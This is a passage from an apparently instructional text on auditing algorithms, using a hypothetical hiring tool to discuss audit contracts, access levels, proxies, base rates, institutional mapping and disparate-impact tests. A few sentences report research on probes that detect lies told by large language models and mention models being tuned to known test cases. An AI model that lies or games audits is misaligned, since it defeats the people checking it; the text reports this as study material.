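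An evaluation may not count as an audit if the evaluator has no right to disclose the findings. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe it as having audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its results to affect the decision to release a model.

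### Who may cut or veto the report

The company may ask for a veto, a right to redact, or only a chance to correct factual errors. Some redaction is easy to defend, such as keeping applicants' answers, or an explanation of how to cheat the scoring, out of a report on the hiring tool. A veto is much harder to defend because the company can use it to block any finding. A company can agree to an audit without one, as pymetrics did in the research agreement it signed with its auditors.

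Redaction is also likely to cause most of the disagreement. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both had publicly endorsed editorial independence a few weeks earlier. They were worried about trade secrets, including the risk that evaluators working inside one company would carry information to a rival. One source said that what the companies regard as intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Two days after the story appeared, Anthropic announced terms that let it require narrow redactions in METR's reports but not veto the reports.

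An auditor has a stronger case for controlling its report if it can protect confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the work by codename. The auditor can also tell readers how much a company's redactions affect the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. If an auditor cannot honestly make a similar statement, the company has redacted too much.

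### Liability and retaliation

An auditor with no contract may break a website's terms of service just by testing it, and the company can respond by closing the auditor's accounts or threatening to sue. To address this risk, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for AI evaluation in 2024, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. A company that hires an auditor could still end the contract after the first bad result, withhold the last payment, or leave the auditor to face a third party's lawsuit alone. The contract can forbid the first two and protect the auditor against the third.

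Giving auditors complete legal immunity would go too far. Lam and colleagues list legal liability for false assurance among the ways to keep auditors independent, since an auditor who risks nothing by approving a bad system has less reason to be careful. Legal protection should cover honest findings, including wrong ones, but not negligence.

Staff also need protection. A recruiter who admits to ignoring the scores may fear for her job, and the consultancy should promise her anonymity only if the contract lets it withhold interview notes from her manager. The auditor is unlikely to learn much if a company lawyer sits in on every interview.

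### Auditing as a market

All these terms are negotiable, and the auditor often negotiates them with the organisation it is auditing. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann centre their critique on this in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. They argue that laws such as the Digital Services Act require audits but leave much of their substance to private contracts, creating a market in which companies and auditors bargain over independence and method.

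Under the EU rules, the platform appoints its own auditor. The platform's compliance officer, who is responsible for finding and reducing its risks, also organises and supervises the audit. The rules treat consultancy and software services related to the audited matters as possible conflicts of interest. But a sentence added after the first draft says that these provisions should not exclude firms that have audited the platform's accounts. Terzis and colleagues read it as an invitation to the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients in 2017 included 497 of the S&P 500 companies. They doubt that such a firm would lightly publish a negative report on a client's recommender system.

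The audit's method is also negotiable. The platform first proposes the benchmarks for its own compliance. An auditor who prefers different ones can add comments to a positive conclusion, and the two sides then adjust the benchmarks from year to year. Platforms may come to prefer auditors whose benchmarks are easy to meet. The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term with no firm definition, so much depends on the auditor's judgement. The auditor may also leave out anything it could not audit if it explains why. Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will use this clause to avoid the hardest social questions. Specialist subcontractors could raise those questions, but the large audit firm that hires them writes the report, and they want it to hire them again.

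This forecast was made before the first reports came out. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues read four of those reports, three by EY and one by KPMG. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the platforms differ. The law restricts the advertising that platforms can show to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, and EY accepted the ages stated by Meta's users as meeting that test. KPMG admitted that it lacked the evidence to assess all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. This difference would give auditors who noticed it a reason to admit less.

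The reports are consistent with the forecast, but they do not show that commercial pressure made them uneven. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, and firms doing these audits for the first time would probably have produced uneven work anyway.

There is still a good case for paid professionals. Someone has to audit the same systems every year, and academics and journalists tend to move on to other projects, as Terzis and colleagues concede. A contract can provide access to code and staff that a newsroom would never get. Accreditation and a code of ethics, which Lam and colleagues favour, would help clients distinguish competent auditors from those who only seem competent. Clients have long paid for financial audits too, but in the United States financial auditors also answer to an oversight board and to securities law. Algorithm auditors mostly lack such oversight, which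 seems a bigger problem than being paid by the client.

Several remedies would work within the market. Regulators could choose the auditors, or require companies to change them regularly. The EU rules already require the auditor to attach its contract to the report and name the staff who did the work. Terzis and colleagues suggest that regulators also publish a list of the information auditors should expect, and make auditors list every document they requested but did not receive. The consultancy could list its own unmet requests for the hiring tool without waiting for a requirement.

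### Levels of access

The word "access" covers several things, and a contract that promises "full access" without listing them promises very little. For the hiring tool, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the auditor receives | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The decision to advance or reject each test application | Selection rates and differences between groups |
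| Scores | The score from 0 to 100 behind each decision | Near misses, and how small changes in an answer affect the result |
| Model internals | The model's parameters and intermediate calculations | What the model has learned to detect, and why it fails |
| Documents, logs and staff | Training data, test reports, override records, interviews | Where a fault came from, and what recruiters do with the scores |

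The last row is separate from the others because an auditor could have every document and never run the model. Outsiders with no agreement sometimes get information another way, as drivers have done by requesting their personal data.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's outputs. "Black-box" access lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs, while "white-box" access lets the auditor examine the whole model. They call documents, data and similar context "outside-the-box" access.

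A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and misses rare failures. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning.

White-box access lets auditors gather evidence from a model's internal calculations as well as its outputs. Suppose the consultancy wants to know whether the scoring model treats applicants differently by sex. It can compare scores for pairs of applications without this access, but each comparison is evidence only about that pair. With access, it can also try to predict applicants' sex from the model's intermediate calculations. If a good classifier cannot do so, the model probably contains little information about sex that could affect its scores. Casper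 and colleagues make this argument about chatbots that flatter their users' political views, and they admit that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

Outputs also reveal little about how to fix a problem. The auditor may find that the tool gives women lower scores without learning whether the cause is the training data, the video analysis or a filter added afterwards. Documents can help identify the cause. If the vendor trained the model on the decisions of one unrepresentative group of recruiters, the auditor may find this in the vendor's records in an afternoon.

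Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see more merit in outputs. They call black-box access the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. The same tests work on any kind of model, the results show how the system would behave in practice, and the company reveals fewer secrets. This is consistent with the claim that outputs are insufficient. The dispute is over when an auditor needs more, which Cen and Alur leave open. Casper and colleagues take much of their evidence from large language models, which accept almost any text, so their case is probably weaker for a small model with a few fixed inputs, though their argument for access to documents applies to almost any system. Some of the researchers also worked for Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from wider access.

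Companies object that giving auditors more access increases the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards used in other fields. An auditor can run analyses through an interface that never releases the model's parameters, or develop tests on a mock version of the model and have the company run them on the real one. In Amsterdam, the city ran tests on the auditors' behalf. Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as inspectors of nuclear facilities do, and sign contracts that penalise disclosure. Employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI developers regularly recruit from one another.

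### How much access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested the trade-off by simulation. Their auditor was a neural network, called a probe, which they trained to carry out an audit task. They varied three resources: the probe's access to a model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its computing power, meaning the size of the probe. They trained probes 64 times for each combination of these resources and measured how well they did on cases they had not seen. If two combinations performed equally well, an auditor could in principle trade one resource for another.

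The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions. For the hiring tool, with selection rates of 0.50 and 0.30, the gap is 0.20. Each model has only one true gap, so the researchers needed many models to train a probe. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with five inputs, one of which recorded group membership. They rewarded unequal predictions in some classifiers and penalised them in others to produce a wide range of gaps. They used 1,155 classifiers to train the probes, 242 to tune them and 253 to test them. Each probe had between 500 and 200,000 parameters and received between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses. At the lowest level of access, the responses were only yes-or-no predictions. Higher levels added the raw score and then the model's three hidden layers, which perform the intermediate calculations.

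More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large probe, predictions alone were quite accurate.

Simple arithmetic points the same way. If the consultancy just compares the selection rates of two random samples, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

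√[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants:

- With 50 women and 50 men: √(0.21/50 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.10
- With 500 women and 500 men: √(0.21/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.03

An error of 0.10 is half the size of the gap. The extra applications fix this by reducing the error, whether or not the consultancy can look inside the model.

The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor submits one input, and the developer returns the model's response to another. In the hiring example, the consultancy submits an application that the tool would reject, and the vendor returns the result for a similar application that the tool accepts. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers for this task. To make each substitute hard to spot, they chose a nearby input for which the model made the opposite prediction with similar confidence.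 They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

With predictions alone, the probes scored about 0.50 however many queries and parameters they had, because a bare "yes" contains no information about the input that produced it. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped. Access was therefore decisive, but these gains bring the average only to about 0.69, far short of reliable detection.

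For the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four large language models. They averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Further layers added very little. However, an auditor with excellent access can still be good at finding only the kinds of problem it has practised on. On kinds of lie absent from their training, even the probes with the most access and data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data sometimes made them worse.

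These results are a reason to ask what an audit is for before negotiating access. If the consultancy wants to estimate a gap, it should use its bargaining power to get more applications. If it suspects that the vendor is doctoring the answers, it needs access to the model's internals, or to run the tool itself. Access to internals doesn't rule out doctoring, because a dishonest vendor could supply them from a different model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues that even white-box access is insufficient if nobody has verified where the evidence came from.

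Contracts should not include the exact numbers from the experiments. The consultancy has one tool to audit and does not have 1,155 similar tools with known gaps on which to train a probe. The classifiers in the experiments took five inputs, while the hiring tool takes written answers and video. The simulated auditor was also given the two groups to compare and a supply of suitable queries, which a real auditor has to work to establish. The experiments did not include documents, logs or interviews, so they cannot show whether a day with the recruiters would help an audit more than access to a hidden layer. The simulated companies also did not delay or refuse requests, or redact what they supplied. Goyal and colleagues intend the method for researchers in controlled conditions and warn that their three tasks do not represent all audits. Better audit methods might also get more from the same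 resources.

### A checklist of contract terms

- **Fee:** The client pays a fixed fee on set dates, whatever the findings. The auditor discloses its other ties to the client and the vendor.
- **Scope:** The contract names the audit target, including the staff who use the system. The auditor may extend the scope within an agreed budget.
- **Access:** The contract lists test queries, scores, internals, documents, logs and interviews separately, with delivery dates. The vendor signs as well as the deployer.
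- **Evidence:** The auditor chooses the test cases and runs them, or watches someone run them, on the version in use.
- **Ownership:** The auditor keeps its conclusions and working papers, and the company keeps its confidential material.
- **Publication:** The company may correct facts and request redactions on listed grounds by a deadline. It has no veto, and the auditor states whether the cuts affect the conclusions.
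- **Refusals:** The report lists what the auditor requested and did not receive.
- **Protection:** The company may not end the contract, withhold payment or sue over findings made in good faith, and it covers claims by third parties. Negligence remains the auditor's own risk. Staff may speak in confidence.
- **Disclosure:** The auditor attaches the contract to the report.

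## Mapping the institution around the algorithm

With the contract signed, the consultancy could ask the vendor for a file of scores and start calculating. It would then miss everyone who gave up at the video step. A better start is to find out how the retailer hires people and where the software comes into it. The work has five steps:

1. Name the decision and its purpose.
2. Ask whether the quantity that the model predicts can stand for that purpose.
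3. Draw every stage that a person passes through, from intake to appeal.
4. For each stage, record who has discretion, what staff write down and what the vendor withholds.
5. Decide where to measure.

### The decision and its purpose

The retailer decides whom to interview, using the score as one input. The tool's purpose is harder to identify, because people in the same company may want different things from it. The call-centre manager may want staff who stay longer than six months, while the head of recruitment may want to spend fewer hours reading applications. The auditor should write down both aims, since the tool could achieve one without the other.

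In their opinion piece *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that every audit should establish who chose the system's objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. They also want auditors to ask who controls the system, who is harmed by its errors and who can contest its results. A hiring tool may save a retailer money by moving work onto applicants, who have to find a quiet room and a working camera, or chase a rejection that nobody can explain. This work is easy to overlook, but Ragnedda and Ruiu would count it as part of the system's performance.

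### Whether the predicted quantity fits the purpose

A developer can only train a model to predict something that someone has recorded. The recorded quantity is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the institution cares about. Many US health systems, for example, use software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They want to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the software predicts how much each patient's care will cost.

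In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The product forecast costs well. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. An accurate cost forecast therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though the developers had left race out of the data.

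To estimate the effect on who got help, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it came from the simulation rather than from a new model. The researchers also trained new models, and the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for the one that predicted total cost, 21.0% for avoidable costs and 26.7% for chronic conditions. A hospital replacing its algorithm should expect results closer to these, though the model that predicted chronic conditions still placed nearly twice as many Black patients in the highest-risk group as the one that predicted total cost.

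Cost was an understandable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. An auditor who accepted this choice and tested only how well the algorithm predicted cost would have found little wrong. To find the problem, the auditor had to ask what else the developers could have predicted. Similarly, the hiring tool's vendor might have used recruiters' past decisions, supervisors' ratings or how long people stayed in the job, and each would favour somewhat different applicants.

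Developers sometimes choose a proxy because it is easy to predict. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country that the audit firm Eticas examined in 2019 and 2020. The system scores 3.9 million children, and its operators present the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated. But the model predicts whether the child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family. The developers had tested five candidate prediction targets and picked the one the model could predict best.

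Many children who suffer serious harm never enter such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The score therefore points caseworkers towards children who resemble past cases, and a child whom the state has always overlooked may well get a low score.

### When the predicted event is rare

The child-welfare model had an AUROC of 0.94, so it would rank a random separated child above a random other child 94% of the time. That sounds excellent, but only about 3 in every 1,000 children were separated. The system raises an alert for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and at that threshold it detected 73% of the separations. For every 100,000 children:

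- Children separated: 100,000 × 0.003 = 300
- Alerts: 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000
- Correct alerts: 300 × 0.73 = 219
- Separated children without an alert: 300 − 219 = 81
- Share of alerts that are correct: 219 / 5,000 = 4.4%

About 1 alert in 23 is correct. Accuracy, the share of all children whom the system classifies correctly, is no more informative. It is 95.1% here, but a system that never raised an alert would score 99.7%.

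Most of this happens because the event is rare. The system raises a false alert for 4,781 of the 99,700 children who were not separated, or 4.8%. If 20,000 of the 100,000 children were separated, and the false alert rate and the 73% detection rate stayed the same, the system would raise 14,600 correct alerts and about 3,840 false ones, so 79% of alerts would be correct. The AUROC could be 0.94 in both cases, because it is based on comparing pairs of children, one from each group, and does not depend on the size of the groups.

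Whether 4.4% is good enough depends on what caseworkers do after an alert. A child with an alert is nearly 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child, so the list might be a sensible way to decide which families to offer help first, but it would be a poor reason to open an investigation. Caseworkers could also stop worrying about a child without an alert because the model is "94 percent accurate", even though it misses about a quarter of separations. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate. An auditor should also ask for the number of false alerts.

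### Every stage from intake to appeal

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send employers a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited this process using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Eticas carried out this audit too. It divided the process into seven stages:

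| Stage | Who decides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy arrives | Employer | A procedure for checking the requirements for discrimination |
| 2. Assignment to an analyst | Agency | Any way to compare one analyst's decisions with another's |
| 3. Choice of search terms | Analyst | A record of the keywords |
| 4. Platform search | Analyst and TalentClue | The platform's matching rules, and a record of the filters used |
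| 5. Results | TalentClue | A record of who was left out |
| 6. Shortlisting | Analyst | Written criteria and reasons |
| 7. Selection | Employer | Systematic data on what happened after the shortlist |

TalentClue's software operates in only two of the seven stages. Its filters include sex and age, so an analyst could exclude every woman or everyone over 50 with one setting, and nobody could find out afterwards. A keyword could have a similar but less obvious effect. The gaps in the table have different causes. TalentClue kept its matching rules secret, while the agency's own staff never wrote down their keywords. The agency could start logging keywords, but it would need a new contract to get the rules. An auditor should therefore record whether someone withheld the missing information or nobody recorded it.

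A full map also covers what people can do about a decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses documents on Avola, a municipal system that automates legal rules, to work out a possible scenario in which a citizen's complaint goes to the ombudsman and then to court. The municipality's impact assessment mentions "legal tests" before deployment but does not explain them. An ombudsman who relied on it might be unable to judge the complaint, and a civil-society group might lack the evidence for a credible lawsuit. At the retailer, the consultancy could ask who reads a rejected applicant's complaint and whether that person can see the score.

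The map may also have to cover what happens after the software produces its output. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that a landslide warning is only as useful as the state's ability to get it from a dashboard to a village and rescue people there. An auditor who tested only the predictions would miss a failure to deliver the warning.

Official documents are a useful start, but they tend to cover the software better than the people. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the paperwork for Canada's system for sorting visa applications. Although officers still make every refusal, the government's peer review dealt mainly with the modelling, which it praised as "excellent, simple and clear", and gave much less attention to how officers decide. An auditor can fill such gaps by watching staff at work, but should observe several people separately because two recruiters in the same office, for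 example, may follow different routines.

### What staff do with a score

*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) notes that public-sector algorithms often shift discretion between front-line staff, software and managers instead of removing it. Institutions often say that a person makes the final decision, but the auditor has to find out where the discretion went and how people use it. People may follow the algorithm's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion).

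*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people followed an algorithm's incorrect advice and how often they failed to follow its correct advice, in an experiment with members of the US public and a sample from West Point, the US military academy. About 45% of the public and 44% of the West Point sample failed to follow correct advice, while only 9.0% and 3.9% followed incorrect advice. The experiment counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, though people may have had reasons other than distrust of the algorithm. The rates could also be quite different in another task.

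People are also poor at noticing when a tool is biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an experiment in which about 60% of people who used a biased hiring algorithm did not recognise the bias, even when researchers prompted them to look for it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that fraud examiners under pressure predictably rely too heavily on risk scores, and that agencies should plan for this when they design the work.

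Experiments with real decisions are rarer. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran one on 19,545 applications to a selective US university, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They built two similarly accurate models to predict admission. For each applicant, they showed admissions officers the score from one model, chosen at random. The two models placed 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

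The officers do seem to have used their own judgement. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise from 4% to 5%, which would matter to an applicant. The university also used the scores as a rough guide with no cutoff, so the result may not apply to recruiters who work down a ranked list.

Staff who depart from a score may make decisions fairer or less fair, and Lee and colleagues summarise field studies that found both. In Allegheny County, staff who screened calls about children reduced a gap between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white.

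The doctors in the health-risk case could see each patient's records and so could have corrected the software, but they changed very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. If it had picked those with the most predicted illness in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

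At the retailer, the consultancy could sample cases in which the recruiter disagreed with the score and ask the recruiter why. If recruiters almost never disagree with the score, the tool is in effect making the decision, regardless of what is written in the manual. If they disagree very often, the consultancy will learn little about who gets an interview by testing the tool. Comparing recruiters with one another would also help, because an average could combine one who always follows the score with another who never looks at it.

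### What the vendor controls

So far the hiring tool has had one vendor, but real products often combine parts from several. One company's parser extracts facts from a CV, another's model ranks the candidates, and the employer sets the cutoff. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that parts that each look unbiased alone may discriminate when combined.

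For example, suppose women pass the parser at 0.85 times the rate of men, and the women who remain pass the ranking model at 0.85 times the rate of the remaining men. Each vendor could truthfully show the retailer a passing result, because each ratio is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Over both steps, however, the ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is below the threshold.

Once someone notices the gap, nobody may be able to explain it, because each company sees only its own part and the cause could be the training data, the ranking, the cutoff or some interaction between them. Fixing it is also difficult because the retailer, which may be legally responsible, cannot change the model, and the vendor cannot change the retailer's cutoff. After an update, a rejection from last spring may be impossible to reconstruct if the vendor did not keep the old version and the retailer did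 not log its settings.

Sharma and Molamohammadi show how responsibility can get lost, but not how often it does, because they reviewed research and laws and did not measure any systems. It happened in at least one real case, in Barcelona, where neither the agency nor the auditors could see how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates, or whether the company had ever tested the results for fairness. For each part of a system, an auditor should record who built it, who can change it, which version is running and who would have to agree to a repair.

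### Where to measure

Once the map exists, the auditor can choose where to count people. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, and an audit that measured only the two ends of the process would have found nothing to report. The shortlisting rates looked different when Galdón-Clavell split them by type of vacancy:

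| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women were at a disadvantage for the better-paid and full-time jobs. Combining all vacancies can hide such gaps, as can pooling several employers' figures. But the figure of 0.786 is hard to compare directly with the overall one, because it measures shortlisting in one salary band, while the overall figure measures hiring for everyone. The hiring figure is also less reliable, since the agency did not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist.

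Some problems do not show up in ratios of selection rates. The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. The auditors had no selection rate to calculate for this group, and noticed its absence only because they compared the candidates with official labour statistics. Older people may not have registered, or searches and employers' requirements may have excluded them. Someone may also have cut off the data at 55, which would make this a fault in the records and not in the hiring.

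The result for non-binary candidates needs similar care. The agency shortlisted 3.51% of them and 11.89% of men, a ratio of 0.295. But there were only 285 such entries, and ten were shortlisted, compared with about 34 at the men's rate. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but the same person can appear in several entries, so a few people could account for much of it. Galdón-Clavell calls the finding indicative.

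Gender was also missing from 24% of records. Yet the audit reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which is too many if 24% of the 497,000 entries lack gender. The percentage and the totals may be based on different records. The data had no information about qualifications or experience, so the auditors could not compare equally qualified men and women. The audit is good evidence that outcomes differed, but the auditors could not work out how much of the difference came from the pool of candidates, the platform or the analysts.

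The choice of dates also matters, because an auditor who had looked at only 2017 or only 2022 would have reached a rather different conclusion. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, show how much a ratio can change between neighbouring stages. They studied 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters see a list of recommended candidates before they search for others. The recruiters could skip the list, and did so for 21,695 jobs. Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's:

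| Who chose the candidates | Candidates counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Those at the top of the list | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | Those contacted | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list | Those viewed | 0.734 |
| Recruiters who used the list | Those clicked on | 0.783 |
| Recruiters who used the list | Those contacted | 0.854 |

A test of the software alone would have produced 0.699 and missed the recruiters' influence, which in this case favoured women. The recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the type of job, so the study cannot prove that using it made the results fairer. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired. One of the two researchers works at Jobindex.

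For the call centre, it makes sense to count applicants at every point where some drop out: the video step, the tool's cutoff, and the recruiters' choice of whom to invite. The ratios at successive steps multiply, so the earlier ratio of 0.40, measured from the start of the application, splits into 0.67 at the video step, where a third of the women gave up, and 0.60 at the tool's cutoff. The video step therefore accounts for a large part of the gap, and adjusting the scores would not bring back the women who gave up there.

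### Who pays for a wider audit

Mapping an institution takes longer than calculating a ratio, and the funder strongly influences how much of the mapping gets done. The Barcelona audit was part of an EU research project whose funding terms restricted the audit to bias. An initial review flagged privacy and governance as possible risks, but the auditors did not measure them.

In much of the world, hardly anyone pays for audits at all. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems in the past decade, or roughly ten to fifteen under the strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. From Eticas's own evaluations, Galdon Clavell and Magaard report four recurring faults:

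- **Convenient proxies:** Developers predict what they can predict well, such as entry into a protection programme, and present it as something else.
- **Inflated performance claims:** A headline figure such as 0.94 loses most of its force once someone takes account of how rare the event is.
- **Unfamiliar populations:** The system scores people unlike anyone in its training data. The child-welfare developers left out 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents, but the system scores them every month.
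- **Bias without the protected characteristic:** The child-welfare model had no field for indigenous status, yet it gave indigenous children higher predicted risk. Leaving out the field mainly made the gap harder to monitor.

All four faults come from the child-welfare audit, and the study gives much less detail about how often they appear elsewhere. They make a useful checklist, but are weak evidence of how common such faults are.

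Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that a lack of funding causes the shortage of audits. They say that skilled auditors appear wherever someone requires audits and pays for them, and that no major funder of AI in these regions requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. Their own experience partly supports this. Every evaluation they describe happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it. In thirteen light-touch assessments across Africa and Asia Pacific, the development teams willingly shared documents, code and data, though they had little to gain.

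Eticas also sells audits, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Money does not remove every obstacle either. Amnesty International, which is well resourced, tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. The child-welfare audit had both funding and access, but the institutions that commissioned it never published the report, which Eticas delivered in March 2020. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want funders to require publication in the contract, before anyone knows what the auditors will find.

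## Turning legal standards into audit criteria

The consultancy now knows how many women and men leave the retailer's hiring process at each step. It cannot yet judge those numbers, because a law against discrimination does not tell an auditor which figure to calculate or how large a gap is too large. To write a criterion that evidence can meet or fail, the consultancy has to settle seven points:

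| Point | Question | Possible answer for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | What does the law require, and of whom? | No unjustified disparate impact; the retailer, and perhaps the vendor |
| Groups | Whom does the law protect? | Women and men, to begin with |
| Comparison | Which outcome counts, and compared with whose? | The share who advance, compared with the most selected group |
| Unit of analysis | Which decisions belong together? | One job, one version of the tool, six months |
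| Threshold | How large a gap calls for action? | A ratio below 0.8 that chance is unlikely to explain |
| Justification | What could excuse the gap? | Evidence that the score predicts performance in the job |
| Alternative | Could another procedure meet the same need with a smaller gap? | A version without the video step |

Some of these choices are legal and some are statistical, so a lawyer and a statistician should make them together, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the retailer can argue for whichever comparison makes it look best.

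Some protected groups are also harder to measure than others. US federal law on job discrimination covers race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, and age from 40 upwards. A ratio works well for sex but badly for disability, because few applicants disclose a disability, and a tool that treats deaf applicants fairly may still penalise people with depression. A criterion about procedure is more useful for disability, such as requiring the retailer to offer every applicant another way to complete the video step. Combinations of groups matter too. In the Barcelona audit, Galdón-Clavell found a ratio of 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55, a disadvantage that the overall figures for women did not show.

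### Disparate impact step by step

*Mobley v. Workday* is a lawsuit over hiring software that several employers used. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains that someone alleging disparate impact has to show a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. The employer then has to prove business necessity. Even if it does, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

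For the call centre, "the hiring process" is too vague to be the practice. The tool's cutoff is specific enough, and 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men got past it. Before asking what caused the gap, the consultancy should check whether chance could have produced it. The usual method is a two-proportion z-test. It starts by assuming that women and men had the same underlying chance of advancing, and estimates that chance by pooling both groups:

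p = (x₁ + x₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (r₂ − r₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the numbers who advanced, n₁ and n₂ the numbers who applied, and r₁ and r₂ the two selection rates. For the hiring tool:

- Pooled rate: (30 + 50) / (100 + 100) = 0.40
- Standard error: √[0.40 × 0.60 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 0.0693
- z: (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.0693 ≈ 2.89

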